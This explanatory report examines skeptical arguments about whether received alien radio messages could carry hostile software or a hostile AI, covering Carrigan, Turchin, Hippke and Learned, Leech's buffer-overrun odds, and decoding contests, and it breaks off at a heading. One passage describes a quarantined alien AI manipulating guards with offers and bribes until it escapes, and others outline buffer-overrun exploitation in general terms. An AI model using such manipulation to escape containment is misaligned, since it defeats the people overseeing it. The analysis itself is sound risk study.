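# The skeptical case against treating received alien messages as a serious hazard

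## The claimed hazard and what its skeptics dispute

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) looks for evidence of technology built by beings elsewhere in the universe. This report covers only passive SETI, in which astronomers listen and send nothing. Novelists since the 1960s, and a few physicists and writers on existential risk since the early 2000s, have suggested that listening alone could be dangerous, because a received message might carry hostile software or a hostile artificial intelligence. Most people who work on SETI do not take this seriously, and some computer-security specialists have ridiculed it. The skeptics' reasons differ considerably, and some skeptics argue against a version of the warning that its more careful proponents no longer defend.

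### What SETI listens for

Most radio searches look for narrowband signals, which occupy a very small part of the radio spectrum and which natural sources do not seem to produce. *SETI@home* (2025) gives about 500 hertz as the width of the narrowest known natural radio emission. *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (Margot, 2026) describes a search with a resolution of 3 hertz, and a signal that narrow would be compelling evidence of a transmitter. Margot's group has so far recorded about 100 million candidate signals from the direction of more than 70,000 stars, and attributes all of them to human technology.

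The same narrowness leaves almost no room for a message. To carry data, a transmitter has to vary its signal, and a signal confined to 3 hertz can change only a few times a second. Margot therefore rates narrowband emissions as poor encoders of information but excellent beacons, meaning signals whose only content is that a transmitter exists. An information-rich signal, from which somebody can recover data, images or machine-readable content, needs a wider band to deliver much of it in a reasonable time. Wide signals are harder to search for because, as *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance what waveform to look for.

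How much of the warning applies to a detection depends on the kind of signal. Michael Garrett, director of the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester, made this point to Cooper (2026) in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*. Cooper concludes that if nobody can recover any content, the detection itself cannot hurt anyone. However, Margot expects that finding a beacon would almost certainly lead astronomers to mount a substantial search for broadband signals nearby.

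### The warning

The idea that an alien message could be harmful began in fiction. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC serial by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, scientists receive instructions for a computer, build it, and find that it works against them. Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at Fermilab, brought the idea into the scientific literature. In *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), he compared harmful signals with biological contamination from space, a remote danger that scientists already recognize. He wanted a decontamination procedure like the one used for the first Moon rocks in 1969, according to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005).

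A second paper, *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?*, followed in 2006. The computer scientist Martyn Amos (2005) had already quoted its central passage in *Little green hackers*. In that passage, Carrigan describes two dangers. One is a virus in the signal that seizes the receiving computer. The other is a message sent openly, with software too opaque to analyse or instructions for building hardware to handle it. Carrigan thought that in both cases the damage might be complete before anybody noticed an attack.

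A sender could transmit, at modest cost, a message far too long for anyone to read through and judge its purpose. Carrigan put a desktop operating system at about 1 gigabyte and an education through graduate school at 1 to 10 gigabytes, as Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) reports. He assumed a radio link carrying roughly 100,000 bits a second. Marcus Leech accepts that figure in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, a paper written to refute Carrigan. At that rate, a gigabyte arrives in under a day.

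Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, argue that precautions cannot make every message safe. A message of 1,902,341 bits, the length used in a public decoding contest in 2017, can encode black-and-white images. Once somebody has worked out the format, analysts can print the images and study them on paper, where any remaining harm comes from what the images mean. Longer technical messages containing equations, large diagrams or compressed data need a computer, and data of this kind is hard to separate from programs. TeX, the typesetting system scientists use for formulas, is itself a full programming language, and a decompression procedure is code that may take billions of steps to run. Nobody can certify such material as safe, because it is impossible to check by hand.

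They argue that quarantine would not remove the hazard. They imagine a message that offers a "galactic library" in the form of an artificial intelligence, which a cautious government runs on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The experiment is pointless unless people talk to the program. It offers a cure for cancer in return for a little more computing power, or makes a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. News leaks, and a movement forms to set it free. They conclude that the program eventually gets out, because every period carries some chance of escape. The arithmetic is right for a machine that runs indefinitely under constant odds. At 1 percent a year, the chance that containment still holds after a century is about 37 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero. The argument is much weaker if the keepers switch the machine off after a week.

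The most detailed scenario also dates from 2018. Alexey Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, describes a message with five parts: a beacon, an introduction to the senders' language, a bait, the design of a simple computer, and a program to run on it. Only the program is strictly necessary. The other parts exist to get it running, and Turchin explains how they might do so:

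1. Astronomers notice a conspicuous artificial source, and near it they find a weaker transmitter that repeats a stream of binary digits. Even 100 digits a second would deliver more than a gigabit in a year.
2. The digits form pictures, scanned line by line as in early television. Any civilization that can receive radio knows what a resistor and a capacitor look like, so photographs of components beside abstract symbols can teach it a notation for circuits.
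3. In that notation the senders draw a universal machine, meaning a computer, however simple, that can carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory. The receivers need not build it. They can write an emulator, a program that makes one of their own computers behave like the machine in the drawing.
4. The bait gives them a reason to go on. It might be medical and energy technology, power over rival nations, protection against some invented enemy, or membership of a galactic network.
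5. The program is a seed AI: a small starting program that is supposed to learn and improve itself into a powerful AI. Once it controls enough machinery, it uses the solar system's material to send the same message onward.

Turchin does not assume that everybody falls for the bait. If tens of thousands of people have a copy, one of them will probably run it out of curiosity, and governments that distrust each other may race to run it first. The scenario does assume that a dangerous AI can fit into a program short enough to transmit, and that other civilizations are near enough to send data yet too far away to come in person. (Turchin also argues that self-copying messages would come to outnumber honest ones, which is a claim about senders.)

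In this version of the warning, the aliens don't need to know anything about Windows, the internet or human beings. They only need a recipient with radio telescopes, computers and some curiosity.

### Two routes to harm

Carrigan's two scenarios differ in whether people choose to run something from the message. In unaided infection, received data takes over a computer that only records or analyses it. In deliberate execution, people decode a program from the message and run it. The two are usually compared to a virus and a Trojan horse. A Centauri Dreams reader made this comparison in 2006 and regretted that Carrigan had put the virus first, since a virus has to exploit particular weaknesses in a particular kind of computer. The reader added that if a signal did work as a virus, that would be strong evidence that it came from Earth.

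Much of the skeptical literature considers only whether an alien message could infect a computer without human help. Leech, a former security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, estimates the odds that a sender who knows nothing about an astronomer's computer could break into it, and finds them vanishingly small. Amos argues without numbers that a virus takes over a computer only if the machine can execute it and something then does. Even if alien code met the first condition, Amos writes, "we would still have to then knowingly run it". Amos offers this as reassurance, but Turchin, who calls direct infection implausible, rests the whole case for the hazard on people knowingly running the program.

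Seth Shostak, senior astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, replied to Hippke and Learned in 2018 in the institute's *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*. He argued, among other things, that a real message would be about as intelligible to us as a digital television signal would have been to the radio pioneer Marconi. If so, nobody would recover a program to run deliberately. The argument does not rule out unaided infection, because a virus does not need its victim to understand it.

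Hippke and Learned's examples involve deliberate execution, though the analyst may not recognize it as such. An analyst who unpacks a compressed file may not think of it as running an alien program, but must first understand the senders' decompression procedure well enough to carry it out. This could also happen with friendly senders. McConnell (2021), in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, considers why a civilization might prefer programs to static pictures in an ordinary message, so code alone would not indicate hostile intent.

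### The chain of conditions

For a message to do harm by deliberate execution, six things have to happen. A sender exists and wants to attack. Somebody on Earth detects the signal, recovers its content and decodes it. The program runs, and it then does harm. The probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities, each of them the probability of one step given that all the earlier ones have occurred:

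P(harm) = P(hostile sender) × P(detection) × P(recovery) × P(decoding) × P(execution) × P(damage)

A product of this kind is never larger than its smallest factor, so a skeptic needs only one factor close to zero. Several moderately low factors also make the product small. Six factors of one in two give 1 in 64, and six of one in ten give one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the factors. Each probability also depends on the earlier steps, however. A sender who wants to attack will design the message for easy decoding, so decoding is more likely for such a message than for an alien text picked at random.

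Unaided infection requires fewer steps because the message doesn't have to be decoded, but execution is much harder because the code has to fit an unknown machine with no human help. The main objections apply to the steps as follows.

| Link | Skeptical objection | Route it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile sender | Advanced aliens could do for themselves anything that humans could do for them (Shostak) | Both |
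| Detection | Long searches have found no transmitter (Margot) | Both |
| Recovery of content | SETI receivers average the signal over seconds or minutes, which destroys any message in it (Shostak) | Both, until astronomers follow up with other equipment |
| Decoding | The message would be unintelligible (Shostak) | Deliberate execution |
| Execution | No sender could write code for computers it has never seen (Leech, Amos, Shostak) | Unaided infection |
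| Execution | People would not blindly follow alien instructions (Siemion) | Deliberate execution |
| Damage | A program on an isolated machine is little direct threat (a reader of Centauri Dreams) | Deliberate execution |

Andrew Siemion, then a doctoral student with the SETI group at Berkeley, raised the objection about alien instructions in Gizmodo's *Is SETI at risk of downloading a malicious virus from outer space?* He expected trust between civilizations to grow over thousands of years. That forecast concerns humanity in general, whereas Turchin's scenario requires only one person with a copy of the message.

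In reply to arguments that stop at one link, Turchin argues that finding one hole is enough to prove a vulnerability, while proving safety requires closing every hole. This does not make any particular chain more likely, but it means that refuting one chain, even completely, leaves the others unrefuted. Skeptics who refute the virus scenario and then declare the subject closed overlook this.

### What the skeptics conclude

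"Aliens cannot hack us" can mean that the harm is impossible, that it is too improbable to matter, or that it is possible but calls for no action now. These claims need different support. A single workable scenario would refute the first. Someone making the second needs at least a rough estimate of the probability and a threshold below which a risk of human extinction can be ignored. The third depends on the drawbacks and benefits of precautions, and someone could accept it while thinking the risk is real.

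Jokes aside, few of the skeptics claim that attacks by alien message are impossible. Leech writes that such attacks are plausible only in Hollywood, but the SETI League quotes Leech as asserting a "near-certainty" that alien viruses are not among the threats that need a defense. Shostak finds it "highly unlikely" that computers will ever be susceptible to alien code, and a Trojan horse merely "unlikely".

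In *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005) called Carrigan's warning the most bizarre movie-plot threat yet. Schneier defines such a threat as "an overly specific attack scenario" (*Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"*) and holds that it makes no sense to defend against one. This reasoning works well where attackers have many options, since blocking one plot just moves them to another. It applies less clearly where a single rule, such as never running received code, would cover many plots at once. On Hippke and Learned's paper, Schneier (2018) commented only that "we're more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs" (*Malware from Space*).

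The two camps disagree less about the probability of harm than headlines suggest. Turchin writes that the risk "may be regarded as minor", and Hippke and Learned call it very small but not zero. Hippke told Universe Today (*If We Receive a Message From Aliens, Should We Delete it*) that a message would very probably be positive, although Learned saw no compelling reason to assume benevolence. Turchin, Hippke and Learned differ from Shostak and Schneier mostly in what they conclude from a small probability of a very large loss.

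Garrett takes a middle position. "I think the concern is legitimate," he told Cooper in January 2026, and Cooper added that a legitimate concern need not override everything else. Garrett thought researchers might study a downloaded AI under quarantine, but that some risk of an outside connection would probably always remain. He also led the International Academy of Astronautics' revision of the field's voluntary rules for handling a detection, the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026). The declaration contains no provision on running received software.

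## Whether a signal could infect a computer without human help

Computer specialists' main objection to Carrigan was that an alien virus would not be compatible with a human computer. Sample (2005) summarized this objection in the Guardian article *Scientists, be on guard ... ET might be a malicious hacker*, writing that breaking into a computer requires knowing how the machine and its software work, and that aliens would know neither. The objection rests on four premises.

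1. Malicious code exploits particular details of the machine it attacks.
2. Those details are historical accidents, so nobody can derive them from mathematics or physics.
3. A sender light-years away cannot observe them.
4. A radio link runs one way, so the sender cannot discover them by trial and error.

If all four hold, the sender has to guess. Leech tried to calculate how likely a guess is to succeed, and the answer depends heavily on how the sender guesses.

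### How data can take over a computer

A computer that records a signal treats it as data. To infect the computer, an attacker needs a fault that makes it run data as instructions. Leech considers the buffer overrun, which the SETI League describes as the flaw that hackers on Earth exploit most often. A program reserves a block of memory, called a buffer, for data from outside. If the program does not check how much data arrives, any surplus overwrites the memory next to the buffer. The memory nearby often holds a return address, which is the location where the processor continues after finishing the current subroutine. The attacker uses the surplus to replace the return address with the buffer's address. The processor then jumps to the buffer and runs the attacker's data as a program.

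For this to work, the attacker has to know how far the return address lies from the buffer, where in memory the buffer sits, and which numbers stand for which instructions. Hackers learn this by reading the program's source code or by taking apart a compiled copy. With that knowledge, they can make the malicious code tiny. The Slammer worm, which spread across the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long.

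Turchin, in *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, reports that programmers also told Carrigan that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory. This claim was too strong as a general defense, since a buffer overrun gets around the separation. It is closer to the truth today, because processors can refuse to run anything in memory reserved for data.

### Which details are accidents

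Leech finds historical accidents at nearly every level of an ordinary computer. Engineers tried three-valued and decimal logic before they settled on binary. The byte has eight bits largely because of the English alphabet. Capital and small letters take about six bits, and punctuation and control characters add a little, but seven, nine, ten or eleven bits would also have worked. Some designs do without a stack, the region of memory that holds return addresses. To spread, a virus must also use the right network protocol. Leech lists more than ten that were once in wide use, including X.25, DECnet and SNA, and thinks picking the right one would be at least as hard as picking the right processor.

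Some of these choices are more accidental than others. Two-state switches are easy to build reliably, so another civilization might well arrive at binary, and binary machines favor powers of two. Leech therefore lets the sender assume that buffers come in powers of two between 128 and 65,536 bytes, which leaves only ten sizes to try. Instruction codes are more arbitrary, because nothing in physics determines which number means "add" and which means "jump". Even human computers differ on this. A trade-press column, Help Net Security's *The Virus That Came From Outer Space*, points out that machines of different makes exchange data easily over the internet, yet a Linux program does not run on Windows without an emulator.

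Even an expert living on Earth can wrongly predict how computers here will develop. In 2005 Leech called memory addresses of about 32 bits a very good bet, because computers had used roughly that size since the 1960s. Desktop computers and phones have since moved to 64 bits.

### Leech's calculation

Leech assumes many advantages for the sender. Both sides have antennas the size of the Arecibo telescope, 305 meters across, and the link carries 100,000 bits a second, Carrigan's figure, which Leech rounds to 10,000 bytes a second. The sender already knows about binary logic, eight-bit bytes, the stack and 32-bit addresses. The astronomers record every bit and run their software with full administrative rights. The sender still has to guess the layout of the memory around the buffer and the address to jump to. Leech supposes 10^8 possibilities for the layout and 10^9 for the address.

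10^8 × 10^9 = 10^17 combinations

10^17 × 256 bytes ÷ 10,000 bytes per second ≈ 2.6 × 10^15 seconds ≈ 80 million years

The shortest attempt Leech considers is 256 bytes. For the longest, 4,096 bytes, the same calculation gives 1.3 billion years. Leech adds that success would take half as long on average, which is right if the sender tries each possibility once and the target doesn't change. But Leech also notes that Linux changes where the stack starts from one run to the next. Failed attempts then rule nothing out, and the average wait for the 256-byte attempt is the full 80 million years.

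Once the processor has jumped to the right place, it must also find a working program there. Leech wrote a short program that overwrites a disk with random data, estimated that a skilled programmer could shorten it to 400 bytes, and allowed another 400 for code to copy it to other machines. The paper then treats the payload as random bytes and uses a guess that 10^9 of all possible 800-byte strings would be viruses of this kind.

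Leech's powers of ten are somewhat too large. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256^400 (about 10^963) strings of 400 bytes and 256^800 (about 10^1927) strings of 800 bytes.

| Quantity | Leech | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Possible strings of 400 bytes | 10^980 | 10^963 |
| Possible strings of 800 bytes | 10^2000 | 10^1927 |
| Chance that a random 800-byte string is a working virus | 10^-1991 | 10^-1918 |
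| Chance that one attempt succeeds, including the overrun | 10^-2008 | 10^-1935 |

The correction makes the attack 10^73 times more likely but doesn't change the conclusion. A link running since the Big Bang would have delivered about 5 × 10^18 attempts of 800 bytes each, only enough to hit on one particular string of almost eight bytes.

The guess of 10^9 working viruses is a bigger mistake, because any virus shorter than 800 bytes still works with arbitrary filler after it. A single virus of 700 bytes yields 256^100, or about 10^241, working strings of 800 bytes. The odds depend mainly on the length of the shortest working virus. Even if it were as short as Slammer, a random string would begin with it only about once in 10^905 attempts, so the sender would still have almost no chance of success.

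### A sender who guesses better

A competent sender would imagine a likely computer and write a virus for it rather than transmit random bytes. The main problem would then be guessing the instruction codes. Suppose the sender knew all 256 operations of a simple processor and lacked only the one-byte code for each. A program that uses 20 different operations needs 20 correct codes, and there are 256 × 255 × ... × 237, or about 7 × 10^47, ways to assign them. This is a toy estimate, because engineers do not number operations at random, which helps the sender, and real instruction formats are more complicated than one byte per operation, which makes the task harder. It is still a fairer estimate than 10^-2008, and 5 × 10^18 attempts would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible assignments.

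The overrun, however, is much easier than Leech makes it out to be. Human attackers rarely need the exact memory layout. They repeat the guessed return address many times so that one copy lands in the right spot, and they put a long run of do-nothing instructions before the program so that a jump anywhere into that run leads to the program. With 4,096 bytes of each, the 10^8 layouts mostly stop mattering, and the 10^9 addresses shrink to roughly 250,000 attempts, which the link could send in two or three days. But the trick requires knowing an instruction that does nothing on the target's processor. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the sender's ignorance of the instruction set, and the 80 million years are not a separate safeguard.

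Leech also multiplies the odds of the guesses as though they were independent. A sender who had the manual for one common processor would learn its instruction codes, address size and usual memory layout together, and the attack would go from hopeless to feasible. Whether such information can reach a sender matters much more than whether the exponent is 905 or 2008.

### What Earth's signals give away

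Leech assumes that the aliens have found Earth through its television and radio, and have learned about the eight-bit byte from subtle clues in the broadcasts. *Simulation of the Earth's radio leakage from mobile towers* (2023) summarizes earlier predictions of what an observer could learn from individual television and radio transmissions: Earth's rotation and orbital motion, some properties of its atmosphere, the distribution of its transmitters and possibly some aspects of its culture. Nothing on that list is close to knowledge of instruction codes.

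Watching the programs is also much harder than detecting the transmitters. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away a civilization with instruments like ours could detect Earth. With a telescope like the Square Kilometre Array, a large radio telescope now under construction, it could detect our planetary radar from 12,000 light-years away. It could detect the Deep Space Network, which NASA uses to communicate with spacecraft, from 65 light-years, and mobile phone networks from 4.0 light-years, slightly less than the distance to the nearest star. The radar and Deep Space Network signals have not yet travelled those distances.

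These are distances for detecting a signal, and reading one is harder. In the formula that Sheikh and colleagues use, the distance grows with the fourth root of the ratio of observing time to channel width. For the Deep Space Network, they assume an hour of observation and a channel 0.01 hertz wide. Reading 1,000 bits a second requires a channel about 1,000 hertz wide and leaves a thousandth of a second to observe each bit. This cuts the range by a factor of nearly 800, from 65 light-years to less than 0.1 light-years. Reading the link from 65 light-years would take a telescope with about 600,000 times the collecting area.

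Some of Earth's radio traffic contains code, such as the software that phones download over mobile networks and the updates that NASA sends to its spacecraft. A distant observer of the phone traffic would receive millions of overlapping transmissions, many of them encrypted. People have also sent a program into space on purpose. According to Vice's *meet the first chatbot sent into outer space*, a prizewinning chatbot named Ella was part of Cosmic Call, a set of messages that a radio telescope in Ukraine beamed at nearby stars in July 2003. The transmission will reach its first target in 2036, so no answer could arrive before the late 2060s. Hippke and Learned recommend that humanity send no code at all.

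The senders' information about Earth would also be out of date, because it can travel no faster than light. In 2005 the security company F-Secure imagined a civilization 25 light-years away that decided in 1980 to attack. It would have seen nothing from Earth later than 1955, and would have had to predict Intel's 32-bit processors and the inner workings of Windows half a century ahead. In general, a sender D light-years away whose message arrives in year T knows nothing about Earth after the year T − 2D. Leech dates the first widespread depictions of computer architecture in popular culture to the 1980s. A message that arrived in 2026 and drew on broadcasts from 1980 would have to come from within 23 light-years.

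That leaves few candidates. According to *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a 2003 Space.com article, Carrigan put the number of stars within 50 light-years at about 400 and suggested that a civilization at that distance might have answered at once. If the stars are evenly spread, only about 40 of them lie within 23 light-years. The nearest star, about four light-years away, has planets, so Help Net Security is wrong to put the nearest planetary system some 900 light-years away.

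None of this helps a sender who has never heard of Earth and transmits to every promising star, because that sender would know nothing about human computers.

### No feedback and little secrecy

A sender who cannot know the details in advance might still learn them by trial and error, as hackers do when they attack programs whose layout they have never seen. Leech points out that these blind attacks need two-way feedback. The attacker sends a guess, watches how the target responds and adjusts the next guess.

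Feedback lets an attacker solve the problem one part at a time. If a sender could tell when it had the memory layout right, it could then search for the address separately, and the whole search would take 10^8 + 10^9 attempts. Without feedback, it must get both right at once, which would take 10^8 × 10^9 attempts. By Leech's figures, transmitting those attempts would take about a year with feedback and 80 million years without it. An interstellar sender gets no feedback unless somebody on Earth transmits a reply, and even then, as McConnell notes, a round trip to the nearest system takes eight years.

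The attempts would also be easy to notice. F-Secure asks whether the aliens could succeed within the first few packets of data, before astronomers noticed a coherent signal and announced a discovery. Failed overruns tend to crash programs, and an astronomer would probably investigate if the software crashed whenever the telescope pointed at one star.

Leech also assumes, generously, that the astronomers save the sender's own digits. A radio telescope stores noisy measurements of the incoming wave, taken at moments set by its own clock, and the observatory decides how many go into each block. To overrun a buffer, a sender needs to control both the values and the amount of data.

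Security specialists generally distrust "security through obscurity", relying on an attacker's ignorance of the system. It usually fails because attackers can get a copy of the system and experiment on it. Leech shares that distrust, but was amused to find that obscurity does protect against aliens, one of the few threats it stops.

### Carrigan's reply and the views of SETI scientists

Carrigan's *The Ultimate Hacker* mentions the argument that the idiosyncrasies of human computer logic and code form an "impenetrable firewall", and suggests ways to test it. Turchin reports that Carrigan later answered that people can reverse-engineer a programming language by working out from a program's text what it does, and from that what its commands mean. According to Turchin, Carrigan took this as support for the idea that an alien virus could infect computers directly.

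A case from 2012 supports part of this. The programmer Poul-Henning Kamp published a program for an unnamed computer and challenged readers to decipher it, pretending that it came from a fragment of an alien machine. fail0verflow's *Unprogramming* describes how a group of hackers worked out the whole program within five days and accidentally identified the code's earthly source. But they had the program to study, and they assumed from the start that human engineers had written it. They estimated that 90 percent of reverse engineering is understanding how the developer thought.

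A distant sender has no sample of human code and no experience of human programmers, whereas people who receive an alien program at least have the program to study. Carrigan's reply describes how people might learn to read alien code, so it makes deliberate execution more plausible, but it doesn't support the idea of a virus that works before anyone has read it.

Sample reports that Carrigan also maintained that some risk remained. F-Secure summed up the warning as a claim that the risk is "non-zero". That is true, but a risk can be non-zero and still be as small as one in 10^905.

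When Gizmodo's science site io9 asked Siemion about viruses, he called infection extraordinarily unlikely but not impossible. The Berkeley group's software never decodes or executes what it receives, but it also doesn't check this input as rigorously as a security-conscious programmer would check data from the internet. Siemion thought that a sender with very deep knowledge of the group's software and computers might be able to overflow a buffer. He made an exception for SETI@home, the project that distributed telescope data to volunteers' computers, because security professionals had vetted it. People on Earth are best placed to exploit the weakness in the group's software. Siemion said that a sender who knew enough to do so would do better to attack satellite ground stations or the billions of mobile phones that are always listening for a tower. If so, the danger would not be specific to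 SETI, and switching off the search would not remove it.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade whom io9 also interviewed, worries more than Siemion does but accepts the main point of the objection. Viruses work better the more specialized they are, and an alien one would have to be "general to a fantastic degree". He suggests that such viruses might have evolved on their own in the networks of an advanced civilization. But evolution would adapt a virus to the machines it lived on. It could favor generality across unrelated kinds of computer only after the virus had jumped from one civilization to another, and the first jump would face the odds described above. All general-purpose computers can in principle run the same programs, but somebody would still have to supply the emulator.

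Infection without human help therefore looks nearly impossible, as far as anyone can judge unknown senders. Leech's exponents are unreliable, but better ones lead to the same conclusion, and a more intelligent sender would still lack the necessary information. The argument would fail only for a sender who had somehow obtained detailed technical knowledge of human computers.

Very little of this argument applies when people run the program deliberately, because they adapt one of their own computers to it and the sender doesn't have to guess the arbitrary details of human computer design. The lack of feedback also matters less, because a program already running on Earth can test its surroundings and get the results immediately, without waiting years for a reply.

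## Whether the receivers could decode a message

If alien messages are as unintelligible as Shostak expects, nobody will be tempted by them or find a program in them to run. But this objection removes the danger only if decoding stays impossible for everyone, not just difficult, because astronomers would keep the recording and anyone with a copy could keep trying for decades.

### From radio wave to meaning

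*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that engineers divide a communication link on Earth into seven layers, from the physical signal up to the application that uses it. The two ends agree on the rules of each layer beforehand, but astronomers who received an alien message would have to infer all the rules from the signal.

1. **Finding the modulation.** The sender varies some property of the wave, such as its strength or frequency, and the receivers have to discover which one and how fast. They fail if the signal is too weak or if their equipment has averaged the variations away.
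2. **Recovering the symbols.** The variations have to become a string of digits. Noise corrupts some of them, and others go missing whenever the Earth's rotation carries the source out of view.
3. **Finding the format.** The receivers need to know where one number ends and the next begins, or how many digits make up a row of a picture. Compression or encryption can hide this completely.
4. **Assigning meaning.** Even a perfectly formatted text is useless to people who cannot tell what its symbols stand for.

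Garrett (2026), in *Beyond the Beacon*, expects the tasks involved in decoding to differ greatly in difficulty. Machine-learning software already recognizes modulation in unfamiliar radio signals, which he calls a tractable and well-posed problem. He warns that success at this does not imply any ability to interpret a message. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) quotes a similar distinction from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who granted that messages often have meaning but held that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem".

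Pictures are the messages whose format is easiest to find. McConnell calls uncompressed digital images "almost trivially easy to decode", because the receivers only have to guess the number of bits per pixel, the order of the bits and one dimension of the picture. Software can do this without any information about what the picture shows. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) tested a mathematical score for structure on the Arecibo message, a picture of 1,679 binary digits that astronomers beamed into space in 1974. The score picked out the right width without any examples of human bodies or antennas. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) treats interpretation, by contrast, as highly dependent on the observer, since one message can mean different things to different recipients.

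### Why an efficient message looks like noise

Suppose a sender writes with four letters, each chosen independently. A makes up half of the text, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. Two binary digits per letter would be enough to tell them apart. But the sender can do better by writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111. Common letters then get short codes, and the average length falls to the minimum that Shannon's formula allows:

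S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter

In the compressed version of a text, zeros and ones are equally common, and no digit helps to predict the next. Anyone who has the code can read the text at once, but to others it looks like a series of coin tosses, because compression has removed the uneven letter frequencies that a codebreaker would use.

Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The physical limits of communication*, extend this result from strings of digits to electromagnetic radiation. They calculate how much information a sender can put into a signal with a fixed amount of energy. The mathematics is the same as for the entropy of a gas of photons, and the best possible signal has the spectrum of a black body, which is roughly that of a star. An observer who did not know the encoding could not tell the signal from black-body radiation by any analysis,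 since any remaining regularity would mean that the sender had wasted capacity. They present this as a thought experiment and do not show how to build such a transmitter.

A message of that kind would pose no danger, because nobody would notice it. Any signal that a search picks out must contain some inefficiency, at least in the part that attracts attention. A sender could still compress the rest, and has good reason to. McConnell gives the example of a photograph of the Earth that shrinks from 27 megabytes to 0.4 megabytes under heavy compression. McConnell thinks an unknown compression scheme would be nearly impossible to guess, but a sender could explain the scheme in an uncompressed introduction. *A question of character* (2014), from the programmer Paul Fitzpatrick's CosmicOS, a teaching language for interstellar messages, similarly puts off compression and error correction until the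 receivers have learned the essentials.

Astronomers could not determine from statistics alone whether a signal contained a message. Garrett points out that very high entropy can indicate either randomness or a compressed or encrypted message. Astronomers would expect moderate entropy from plain text, but interstellar gas and faulty instruments can also add structure to a signal.

### Tests with simulated messages

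The most realistic test so far was A Sign in Space, an art project directed by Daniela de Paulis. On May 24, 2023, the European Space Agency's Trace Gas Orbiter transmitted a simulated alien message from Mars orbit. Two observatories in the United States and one in Italy received it, according to the International Astronautical Federation's *Global outreach and cultural impact of A Sign in Space* (2024). They put the raw recordings online, and about two million people downloaded them within a week. NewsNation's *Father-daughter team deciphers simulated message from space* describes the message as jumbled together with other data from the spacecraft. ESA reports that 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract it.

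The volunteers extracted an image of white dots on a black background and shared hundreds of interpretations, including translations into braille and Morse code. Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter in the United States, solved it on June 7, 2024, more than a year after the transmission. In their explanation, quoted in De Paulis's *A Sign in Space Message Decoded*, the dots were the starting position of a cellular automaton, a grid that changes step by step under a fixed rule. The Chaffins divided the grid into two-by-two blocks of cells and, following instructions in the message's header, rotated only the blocks that contained a single dot. After 6,625 steps, the 625 dots formed a diagram of five amino acids for one frame. Clusters of one, six, seven and eight dots stood for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, whose atoms have those numbers of protons.

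The solution is convincing because a very simple rule turned scattered dots into a detailed diagram, which is unlikely to happen by chance. It did not establish the purpose of the message. De Paulis announced the solution with the question "what does it signify?", and ESA compares interpreting the message to interpreting an artwork. The Chaffins also had to run the senders' procedure thousands of times before a picture appeared, so even viewing a picture may require running a computation the sender chose.

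René Heller, an astronomer at the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research, ran an easier test as a public contest. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller 2017) describes the contest, which began in April 2016 when he posted 1,902,341 binary digits on Twitter and Facebook. Hippke and Learned later used the same message length. Contestants did not need to find the modulation or recover the symbols. They knew the signal's frequency and that its source was 50 light-years away, and they had to answer six questions about the senders.

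The length of the message was a clue to its format, because it is the product of three prime numbers, 7 × 359 × 757, and the digits therefore fit into very few rectangles. Arranged correctly, they form seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. A frame, a page of counting and a page of prime numbers come first, followed by a picture of a wave with the number 1.6368 × 10^34 above it. Contestants could work out from the frequency that the signal's wavelength was 66.3 centimeters. Dividing that by the number above the wave gives the senders' unit of length, about 4.05 × 10^-35 meters. The next page shows an alien and the number 6.048 × 10^34, which is its height in these units, or 2.45 meters. No common language was necessary because both sides could measure the radio wave.

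The first solutions arrived the day after the posting. By the deadline in June, Heller had 66 correct entries from 71 people, two of them high school students. About half of the entries had benefited from public discussion and spoilers. Few submissions were correct until somebody posted a spoiler on Reddit on May 7, after which most were. Heller also gave three hints, one of which revealed that the message was a black-and-white image. He acknowledges that his questions may have told people what to look for, and that a real message might not have a single correct interpretation.

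Crowds were not always so successful. In 1962 the astronomer Frank Drake tried an early version of the Arecibo message on the nine other participants of a SETI conference. Heller recounts that only Bernard Oliver answered, with a string of digits that formed a picture of an olive in a martini glass, so he had obviously worked out that the message was a picture. An electronics engineer who had seen the message in a magazine for amateur codebreakers solved it about a year later.

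All these tests used messages made by humans, so success at decoding them is weak evidence of how well people would understand aliens. Heller regards a truly blind test as impossible, because it would need two civilizations that had developed astronomy independently, and people everywhere now learn the same science. His contestants did not even represent humanity well. None of the successful ones lived in Africa, China or India, perhaps because he had written the call in English. The Chaffins recognized amino acids because human chemists draw them in a similar way. Failure in these tests would have been more informative, since people who cannot read puzzles made by other people can hardly expect to read alien ones. Because people did work out the formats, skeptics can no longer make that argument about them.

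A low success rate also offers little protection. Thousands of people worked on A Sign in Space and one family solved it, but once the family had published its method, anyone could repeat it.

### Whether meaning needs a shared context

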